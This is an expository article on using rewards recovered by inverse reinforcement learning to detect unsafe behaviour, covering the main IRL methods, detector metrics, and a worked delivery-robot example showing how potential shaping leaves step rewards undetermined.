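# Rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning as features for detecting unsafe behaviour

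## Reward functions, demonstrations and anomaly detection

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, such as recorded trips by skilled drivers. The function assigns a number, the reward, to every action in every situation, and it is fitted so that the drivers' behaviour receives a high total reward. Engineers have mostly wanted this function for training machines to drive like the experts. It can also be used to monitor other drivers, human or machine, because actions with low rewards may be a sign of a problem. The reliability of that sign depends on where the rewards come from and what counts as a problem.

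### Decision processes

Reinforcement learning, the older field that IRL inverts, trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard way to model the agent's world is as a Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate with a car merging onto a congested freeway. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, in this case the positions and speeds of the cars. The *action* $a$ is what the agent does in that state, such as braking. A state and the action taken in it make one *step*, and the steps from start to finish make up a *trajectory*. Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. They depend only on the present state and action (the "Markov" property), so the state has to contain whatever matters for what happens next. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid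 s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a single number for the step.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, a weighted total of the rewards along the trajectory:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Suppose an agent can either stay put for a reward of 0 or take three steps with rewards of $-1$, $-1$ and $10$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the three steps is $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$, so the agent should take them. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the return is $-1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = -1$, so the agent should stay put. Because the same rewards can lead to opposite behaviour, inferring rewards from behaviour requires knowing or guessing $\gamma$.

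The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in every state, and those highest values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The optimal value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Reward and value often differ. With the larger discount factor, the agent should take the two tedious steps despite their low reward, because they lead to the reward of 10. A monitor that raised an alarm at every low reward would stop the agent at those steps.

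### The inverse problem

All this assumes that someone has written down the reward. That is easy in chess, where Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is harder for driving on a freeway. Arora and Doshi try +1 for an action that brings the speeds of the two cars closer together and −1 for one that moves them further apart, but point out that this leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind.

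Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, went the other way and asked how to extract the reward from observed, optimal behaviour. Their problem takes the rest of the decision process as given. It also takes as given the expert's policy $\pi_E$ or, in what they call the more realistic case, a finite set of the expert's trajectories. The task is to find a reward under which no policy beats the expert's:

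$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi_E\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

When the number of states is finite and the reward depends on the state alone, this comes down to a set of linear inequalities. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives them in matrix form, which is easiest to follow in two parts:

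$$V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R, \qquad P_E V \ge P_a V \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

$R$ lists the rewards of the states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_E$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities for the expert's action and an alternative. The first part calculates $V$, the states' values under the expert's policy. The second compares the average value of the next state after each action, and it holds when no alternative leads, on average, to a more valuable next state.

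A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes all policies equally good. Many nontrivial reward functions pass too, so IRL finds *a* reward that would explain the behaviour. This *recovered reward* may differ from the one the expert acted on.

Ng and Russell's version also assumes that the expert is optimal, which real demonstrators seldom are. Rawat and Rust describe a further technical problem. The best policy in a decision process normally picks the same action every time it reaches a given state, but the people in the data act differently in what looks like the same situation. Economists who estimate such models explain this by assuming that the person saw something the records omit. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that experts choose better actions more often without always choosing the best, as in maximum entropy IRL. Inferring a reward from behaviour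 requires some such assumption. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model, and they expect the standard models to be wrong in most situations.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes behaviour cloning, a simpler alternative to inverse reinforcement learning that fits a policy directly to the demonstrations without using a reward. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, favoured recovering the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi likewise point out that a small change in how noisily the environment responds can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. A reward that still applies in new conditions is attractive for a monitor, because an agent that has gone wrong is likely to be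 in states the experts never visited.

But the people who developed IRL had other purposes in mind. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell gave two, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward for training an agent. For those purposes, the natural test of a recovered reward is the behaviour it produces. Arora and Doshi argue for this kind of test because two reward functions can differ numerically and still have the same optimal policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That figure measures the quality of the routes the model recommends. It does not show whether the reward for any one street is right, so a recovered reward can pass the usual IRL tests without anyone having checked the values that a detector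 scoring single steps would use.

### Learning what is normal

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, if normal data have probability density $p^+$, the anomalies are the points $x$ with $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ is low enough that normal data seldom meet this condition. In most applications $p^+$ is unknown, so a detector uses an estimate of it or another score that tends to be low where normal data are rare. For behaviour, the demonstrations are the normal examples, and the recovered reward is one candidate for the score.

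Training a classifier on both normal and harmful examples would be preferable, but this is usually impossible. Ruff and colleagues note that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that where they do, they are too few and too varied to represent all the ways in which things go wrong. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review of methods that learn from a single class, gives the example of a machine whose normal operation is easy to measure. Collecting examples of the other class would mean letting the machine fail in every way it can, which would be dangerous with an agent that can injure people. The detector therefore learns what is normal and treats departures from it as suspect. As a result, it also reacts when normal conditions change, for instance when the lighting changes or a sensor is replaced with one from a different manufacturer.

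Whether an observation is anomalous can depend on its context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a day below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. A trajectory can also be anomalous as a whole even though each step is normal, as when a driver circles the same block for an hour by making ordinary right turns. A detector that scores one step at a time can miss this kind of anomaly unless the state includes enough of the history.

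### Unusual and unsafe

The definition of an anomaly so far does not mention harm. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a traveller who logs in to e-mail from a hotel computer abroad and gets a warning that someone is trying to enter the account. The login is anomalous but harmless. Harmful behaviour can also be common. Suppose the drivers in a warehouse have reversed their forklifts without looking for years. A detector trained on demonstrations of their driving would classify the next blind reversal as normal, even if somebody were standing behind the forklift. An *unsafe state* is one in which harm occurs or has become likely, however common the state may be.

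Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show the same mismatch, in both directions, for image classifiers. One of their networks correctly labelled 93.7 per cent of unaltered test photographs and 80.4 per cent of the same photographs at a brightness factor of 2. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The network also mistook an unaltered picture of a frog for a ship, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs has no basis for flagging that error. After testing six monitors on 54 combinations of dataset and network, Guérin and colleagues concluded that very good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They recommended testing a monitor directly on whether it catches errors.

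That advice is harder to follow with agents than with labelled photographs, because examples of harmful behaviour are scarce. It still seems right, since a few dozen incidents may be too few to train on but enough to show that a detector misses most of them.

A recovered reward may help anomaly detectors distinguish unsafe behaviour from merely unusual behaviour, since it is supposed to reflect what the experts were trying to achieve as well as how often they took each action. Actions the experts went out of their way to avoid should receive a low reward, but the demonstrations give no reason to lower the reward for an unsafe action they never avoided, such as reversing a forklift, so it would go undetected.

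A detector can use the recovered reward in three ways. It can raise an alarm when the reward falls below a threshold. Oh and Iyengar (2019) did this in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they believe was the first use of IRL for anomaly detection. It can also pass the reward, along with other inputs such as speed, to a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give the reward. Or it can compute the best plan under the recovered reward and measure how far the agent's behaviour falls short of it.

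### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector watches 1,000 steps, of which 50 are unsafe, and raises 60 alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe step | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
| Safe step | 20 (false positives, FP) | 930 (true negatives, TN) | 950 |

The detector is right on 970 steps, an accuracy of 97 per cent. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 95 per cent, so researchers report other figures.

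*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 40/60 = 0.67. *Recall* is the share of unsafe steps that set off an alarm, TP / (TP + FN), here 40/50 = 0.80. One can usually buy more of either with the other by moving the threshold. *F1* combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{80}{110} = 0.73$$

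True negatives appear nowhere in F1, and this can flatter a useless detector. On a test set split evenly between safe and unsafe steps, a detector that raises an alarm at every step has precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four cells:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{37{,}000}{51{,}759} = 0.71$$

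It runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). For the detector that always raises an alarm, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

These figures all describe one setting of the threshold, while *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all settings. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe step gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

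AUC does not account for how rare unsafe steps are, though their rarity matters a great deal in practice. If only 5 steps in 1,000 were unsafe, the detector in the table, with the same recall of 0.80 and false alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, would catch 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.16, but its AUC would be unchanged.

The meaning of recall also depends on what the rows stand for. If the tester labels steps as anomalous or normal, a recall of 0.80 means that the detector finds 80% of the anomalous steps, but it may still miss every unsafe step that is not anomalous.

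### The delivery robot

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a delivery robot carries parcels from a start S to a goal G through one of two aisles. Aisle A is dry, and aisle X has a wet floor. From S the robot can enter either aisle, and from an aisle it can only go to G. Every move succeeds, so a trajectory has two steps, "at S, enter A" and then "in A, drive to G", or the same steps through X.

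Experts steered the robot on 100 recorded trips, choosing A in 95 and X in 5. The records contain no rewards and no label marking the wet floor as dangerous, and nobody noted why five trips went through X.

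## How a reward is learned from demonstrations

The delivery robot's experts entered aisle A on 95 trips and aisle X on 5. Existing detectors use methods that make different assumptions when they turn such counts into a reward. Each method assigns a number to every step, but the meaning of a low number depends on the method.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to model taxi drivers, who do not all take the same route between two places. Their method takes the demonstrations, the transition probabilities and a list of *features*, which are measurable properties of a step such as the speed limit or the number of lanes. The reward of a step is a weighted sum of its features, and the method learns the weights $w$. If $\phi(\zeta)$ is the sum of the features along a trajectory $\zeta$, the total reward of the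 trajectory is $w \cdot \phi(\zeta)$.

Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the experts' average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would favour some trajectories for reasons that the features do not supply. It has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(\zeta))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(\zeta'))$$

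Trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.72. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the method also multiplies a trajectory's probability by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

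The best weights make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Since $\log P(\zeta \mid w) = w \cdot \phi(\zeta) - \log Z(w)$, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

$$L(w) = w \cdot \bar\phi_E - \log Z(w)$$

where $\bar\phi_E$ is the experts' average feature count. The derivative of the first term is $\bar\phi_E$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is

$$\frac{1}{Z(w)} \sum_{\zeta} \phi(\zeta)\exp(w \cdot \phi(\zeta)) = \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid w)\,\phi(\zeta)$$

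which is the feature count that the model expects. The gradient is therefore the demonstrated count minus the expected count:

$$\nabla L(w) = \bar\phi_E - \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[\phi(\zeta)]$$

The robot example needs only one feature, "enters X", which equals 1 for the step "at S, enter X" and 0 for every other step. A trip through A then has a total reward of 0, a trip through X has a total reward of $w$, and the model gives X a probability of $e^w/(1+e^w)$. At $w = 0$ this probability is one half, so the gradient is $0.05 - 0.50 = -0.45$ and the weight must fall. An update of that size lowers the weight to −0.45, where the probability is still 39 per cent and the gradient is −0.34. The weight settles at $w = \ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$, where the probability is exactly 5 per cent.

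A detector would therefore receive −2.94 when the robot enters X and 0 at every other step. The −2.94 encodes only that the experts chose X one nineteenth as often as A, so it would be the same whether they avoided X because the floor was slippery or because the aisle was noisy. If they had never entered X, the gradient would be negative at every weight, and $w$ would keep falling until training ended or a penalty on large weights stopped it. So for actions that no expert took, which are often the ones a detector most needs to score, the size of the reward depends partly on the engineer's settings.

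The method learns weights on features, so it can carry over to new places in a way that counting alone cannot. A weight on "wet floor" would apply to every wet aisle, including those no expert had visited. Ziebart and colleagues described more than 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh with 22 feature counts and fitted the weights to trips by 25 taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. This was the best result among the methods they tried, but about a fifth of the distance in ordinary trips still departed from the prediction. A detector that treated every departure as suspect would therefore raise many false alarms.

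### Estimating the sum from samples

$Z$ is difficult to calculate because it sums over all possible trajectories. With four actions and fifty steps, there are $4^{50}$ action sequences, or about $10^{30}$. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backward from the destination. At each state they compute the combined weight of all continuations, which gives the probability of each action. They then work forward to find the expected number of visits to each state. This method requires a list of the states and a known transition model. A robot arm with ten sensor readings, each divided into 100 levels, has $10^{20}$ states, and the exact transition probabilities are unknown for most physical robots.

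Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the sum from a sample of trajectories instead. They write in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of the total reward $R(\zeta)$, their estimate from $M$ sampled trajectories is

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

where $q(\zeta_j)$ is the probability that the sampling policy produces that trajectory. The division, known as *importance weighting*, corrects for trajectories that the policy produces too often or too rarely. Suppose that the robot's weight is still 0 and a sampling policy makes ten trips, eight through A and two through X, in line with its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The A trips contribute $8 \times 1/0.8 = 10$ and the X trips $2 \times 1/0.2 = 10$, so the estimate correctly gives each aisle half of the total. Without the weights, X would get only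 a fifth. Some earlier work had suggested leaving them out, and Finn and colleagues show that doing so makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent and fails to recover good cost functions.

The ideal policy for sampling would produce each trajectory $\zeta$ with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\zeta))$, but the method is still learning $R$. In each round, guided cost learning therefore runs the current policy, adds the new trajectories to a pool, uses the pool to update the reward, and then improves the policy under the updated reward.

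The pool also has to include demonstrations when the batches are small. If every sampled trip went through A, raising the reward for X would make the five demonstrations through X more probable without increasing the estimate of $Z$. The weight would then rise without limit, and the aisle the experts avoided would end up with an enormous reward. Finn and colleagues report that their objective often became unbounded in this way when they left the demonstrations out.

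The reward in this method is a neural network that takes the state and action directly as input, so nobody has to design features. The detector by Oh and Iyengar learns its reward this way from GPS tracks. For each recorded point, the network takes in the current position, the starting position, the time since departure and the velocity, and returns one reward. As in maximum entropy IRL, the reward is meant to reflect how probable the behaviour is for the expert, but its accuracy is now limited by the sample used to estimate it. Finn and colleagues accept that a small number of demonstrations may not be enough to learn a cost function that holds everywhere, and suggest keeping the learned policy in such cases. This does not help a detector that needs the reward itself, especially in places the experts did not go.

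### Rewards from a discriminator

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, replaces the estimate of $Z$ with a contest between two networks. It needs demonstrations and an environment in which to run a policy. One network, the *generator*, is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other, the *discriminator*, looks at single steps and estimates the probability $D$ that each came from the expert. Fu and colleagues give it a particular form:

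$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator's policy and $f$ is the function to be learned. The generator receives the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. In theory, training ends when the generator behaves exactly like the expert. The discriminator can then only guess, so $D = 1/2$ at every step, which implies that $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the log-probability of the action under the expert's policy. This is the *soft advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the expert's usual choice in that state.

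The table gives the robot's numbers for two generators, one that picks an aisle at random and one that matches the experts. The discriminator is fully trained in both cases.

| | Enter A | Enter X |
|---|---|---|
| $D$, random generator | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, random generator | 0.64 | −2.30 |
| $D$, matching generator | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, matching generator | 0 | 0 |
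| $f$ | −0.05 | −3.00 |

The discriminator's output measures how the expert differs from the current generator, so it carries no information once the generator matches the expert perfectly. Fu and colleagues therefore reject the discriminator of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method without the special form, as a source of rewards. A detector could still get a signal from a discriminator if training had stopped early, but the signal would depend on when training stopped. The function $f$ does not have this problem. Before rounding, its two values differ by 2.94, the same gap that maximum entropy IRL found.

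A log-probability under the expert depends on the conditions in which the expert worked. Fu and colleagues trained rewards in a small maze and then moved the wall. The rewards that depended on both state and action still encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. To fix this, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a term that absorbs potential shaping, and kept only the reward. Potential shaping is a change to the rewards that leaves the best behaviour the same. A policy trained on the state-only reward reached the goal in the altered maze. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. In that test, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy learned with GAIL and copied over.

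Fu and colleagues can guarantee that the state-only version recovers the true reward, up to a constant, only if the true reward depends on the state alone and each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. The state-only version also makes monitoring harder, because it assigns the same reward to braking and accelerating in the same traffic. A detector could identify the wrong choice only from the situations that follow.

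### Rewards from rankings

All these methods take the expert's behaviour as the standard, so they would give the forklift drivers' blind reversing a good reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start from trajectories that somebody has ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. Their method, T-REX, needs only the states and the ranking, without the actions. If $R(\zeta)$ is the sum of the rewards that a neural network gives to the states in a trajectory, the model's probability that trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$ is

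$$P(\zeta_i \prec \zeta_j) = \frac{\exp R(\zeta_j)}{\exp R(\zeta_i) + \exp R(\zeta_j)}$$

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct order. If the better trajectory's total reward is 1 higher than the other's, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Learning the reward this way is an ordinary classification problem that involves no policy or environment.

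The ranking applies to whole trajectories, however, and a detector usually has to judge single steps. In experiments with simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues trained T-REX's reward model on 5,000 pairs of fifty-step excerpts and gave each excerpt the rank of the trajectory it came from. A good stretch of a bad trajectory therefore counted as bad. The loss also depends only on the total reward for each excerpt, so it does little to show which of the fifty steps deserved a low reward. This matters less for training a new policy, which was the purpose of T-REX. Policies trained on its rewards often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

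Ranking demonstrations by hand is tedious, and old recordings rarely come with ranks. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that produces the ranking automatically. D-REX first fits a policy to the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. It then runs this policy with increasing amounts of noise, taking a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, and ranks the resulting trajectories by $\varepsilon$, with the noisiest at the bottom. T-REX then learns the reward from this ranking. The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes performance worse. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance did fall almost steadily as the noise increased.

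A clone of the robot's experts would enter X with probability $0.05 + 0.45\varepsilon$, which is 5 per cent without noise, 27.5 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 50 per cent at $\varepsilon = 1$. Trips through X are more common in the lower ranks, so X gets a low reward. If the experts had split their trips evenly between the aisles, noise would not have changed how often the clone entered X, and the two aisles would have got about the same reward.

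A reward learned this way measures how far behaviour is from noisy behaviour, which is promising for safety because random actions tend to cause accidents. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the learned reward included a large penalty when a collision with an enemy was imminent. If a simulator is available, the cloned policy can produce crashes that are missing from the demonstrations. But a car that follows another much too closely at a steady speed does not look like a car with random steering, so the ranking gives no particular reason to score it low. The automatic ranking can also lead to a poor reward. Policies trained on D-REX rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, but in *Pong* the policy averaged −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14.

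In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) chose noise-based ranking for a detector that monitors self-driving cars. Its network reads 240 laser distance measurements together with lane and roadside sensors and gives each observation a reward, which a classifier later uses. They rejected maximum entropy IRL, arguing that it assumes an optimal expert. This is overstated because maximum entropy IRL allows for occasional mistakes, but their concern is justified for mistakes that experts make often.

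### Learning from fixed records

Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL both run a partly trained policy while they learn the reward. Without a good simulator, that policy has to act among the people the detector is meant to protect. Recent estimators instead try to recover the reward *offline*, from a fixed set of records.

One approach runs the maximum entropy calculation in a learned simulation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a 2023 method of this kind by Zeng and colleagues. The method estimates the transition probabilities from the records and solves for the best policy inside that model, with a penalty that discourages high values for steps outside the records. The penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in the model, but it may make the reward less useful for detecting unsafe behaviour. If the penalty already keeps the policy away from unfamiliar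 steps, the gradient does little to lower their reward. The method must still solve for a new policy each time the reward changes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes that loop, because training a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state already solves the maximum entropy problem. If the reward is $r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the exponentiated rewards in each state are the action probabilities, which add up to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state has a future value of zero and the policy that this reward implies is $\pi_E$ itself. For the robot, the rewards are −0.05 for entering A, −3.00 for entering X and 0 for driving on to the goal, the same numbers as $f$ in adversarial IRL.

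Behaviour cloning alone can supply a valid maximum entropy reward, which makes it a useful check on any IRL detector. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it gives better estimates where data are thin or picks a more meaningful reward among the many that fit. The paper's method does the second. The engineer sets the average reward in each state under a reference choice of actions, and regression then finds the one fitting reward that meets this condition. If the engineer sets the rewards for entering A and for driving on to the goal to 0, X again gets −2.94. The theory requires the expert to have a nonzero probability of taking every action. For an action that never appears in the records, the reward rests on the classifier's extrapolation.

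Classification is awkward when actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot hand. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion policy, a network that learns to remove noise added to expert actions. The network's corrections point toward actions more typical of the expert. Under the maximum entropy model, an action's value (its reward plus the discounted value of what follows) rises in the same directions. The method fits a value function to these directions, which determine the value only up to a constant in each state. It then estimates that constant and subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. On four sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the method matched or beat the best existing methods at recovering rewards, and in most settings it trained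 two to three times faster than the fastest of them. The network learns its corrections from situations in the expert demonstrations, so the method still has to extrapolate the reward in unfamiliar situations.

Large collections of records usually come from many people of varying skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fits a reward between 0 and 1 to fixed records from several imperfect demonstrators, and notes that learning the advantage directly is more efficient when nobody needs the reward itself. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's steps as a mixture of good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions, and trains a classifier to predict who produced each step. This method does not require knowing in advance who is skilled.

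Suppose two drivers contribute equally many steps, and 90 per cent of the first driver's steps are good but only 30 per cent of the second's. A step found only in good driving then comes from the first driver with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 0.75$, and a step found only in bad driving with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.7) = 0.125$. The method works backward from such probabilities, alternating between estimating each person's skill and scoring each step by its probability of being good. It uses a few expert labels to identify which of the two kinds of behaviour is good. Even when only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's behaviour was good, policies trained with these scores performed about as well as policies trained on the good demonstrations alone.

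For a detector, the probability that a step is good is easier to interpret than a reward with no fixed scale, and a mistake does not count as acceptable just because it is common. But Pan and colleagues assume that all demonstrators share the same good and bad behaviour and differ only in how much of each they show. If the most skilled driver also works the night shift, the method may score driving in the dark as good driving because it distinguishes that driver from the others.

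## What the demonstrations determine about the reward

Maximum entropy IRL put the −2.94 on entering the wet aisle because the engineer gave the model the feature "enters X". The feature "leaves X" also equals 1 once on every trip through X and never on a trip through A, so with that feature the same calculation would have put −2.94 on the step out of the aisle and 0 on the step in. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping and predict the same trips, so more trips could not show which is right.

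### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They wanted to speed up training by adding rewards for progress without changing what the agent ends up doing. Careless additions can change it. Klassen (2016), in a lecture of the same title, recalls a simulated bicycle whose trainers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

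Potential shaping avoids this by giving every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adding the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding towards it earns, and a full circle earns nothing extra. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added terms come to

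$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel. For example, $\Phi(s_1)$ appears as $+\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ in the first step and as $-\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ in the second. If every trajectory ends in a final state with potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same for all trajectories from the same start, so it cannot affect which of them is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

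### Four rewards for the same trips

The delivery robot's trips are undiscounted ($\gamma = 1$) and all end at G, which has potential 0. The table gives three shaped versions of the reward that penalises entering X. The last row shows which steps set off an alarm at a threshold of −2.

| | Entry reward | Exit reward | Split reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | none | 2.94 at X | 1.47 at X | −3 at A |
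| At S, enter A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| In A, drive to G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| At S, enter X | −2.94 | 0 | −1.47 | −2.94 |
| In X, drive to G | 0 | −2.94 | −1.47 | 0 |
| Total for a trip through A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for a trip through X | −2.94 | −2.94 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Alarm | entering X | leaving X | never | entering either aisle |

The entry reward triggers the alarm while the robot is still at S and somebody can stop it, but the exit reward triggers it when the robot is already on the wet floor. The split reward never triggers it, and the shifted reward triggers it on all 100 of the experts' trips. Yet under all four rewards, a robot that chooses as the experts did would take X on 5 per cent of trips.

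Standardising the rewards does not help, because it removes scale and offset but not shaping. The normality score of a step is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Over the experts' 200 steps, the entry reward has an average of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so entering X scores −6.24 and every other step scores 0.16. Multiplying all the rewards by ten or adding five to each would leave these scores unchanged. But the exit reward consists of the same 200 numbers attached to different steps, so leaving X scores −6.24 and entering it scores 0.16.

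### How much remains open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy under the maximum entropy model. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces the expert's policy and makes $v$ the value function:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

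The demonstrations determine the logarithm, but $v$ can be chosen freely. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ undetermined. The robot has four step rewards but only one independent probability, the 5 per cent for X. The engineer's assumptions supply the other three numbers, even if the engineer is unaware of making them. Economists knew of this problem earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

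*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the analysis to other models of the expert and to rewards that depend on the outcome of a step. Demonstrations determine outcome-dependent rewards less precisely, because moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action doesn't change the behaviour as long as the average stays the same. Suppose that driving fast makes the robot slip once in 100 times. A reward of −100 for slipping and 0 otherwise then fits the same behaviour as a reward of −1 for driving fast, whether or not the robot slips. A detector that used the second reward would give a slip and a safe passage the same score.

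The demonstrations determine much less if the model assumes that the expert is strictly optimal, because the model then uses only which actions the expert takes, not how often. The robot's experts used both aisles, so such a model would treat the aisles as equally good and give a trip through X no penalty. The value of −2.94 therefore depends on the assumption that experts make worse choices less often.

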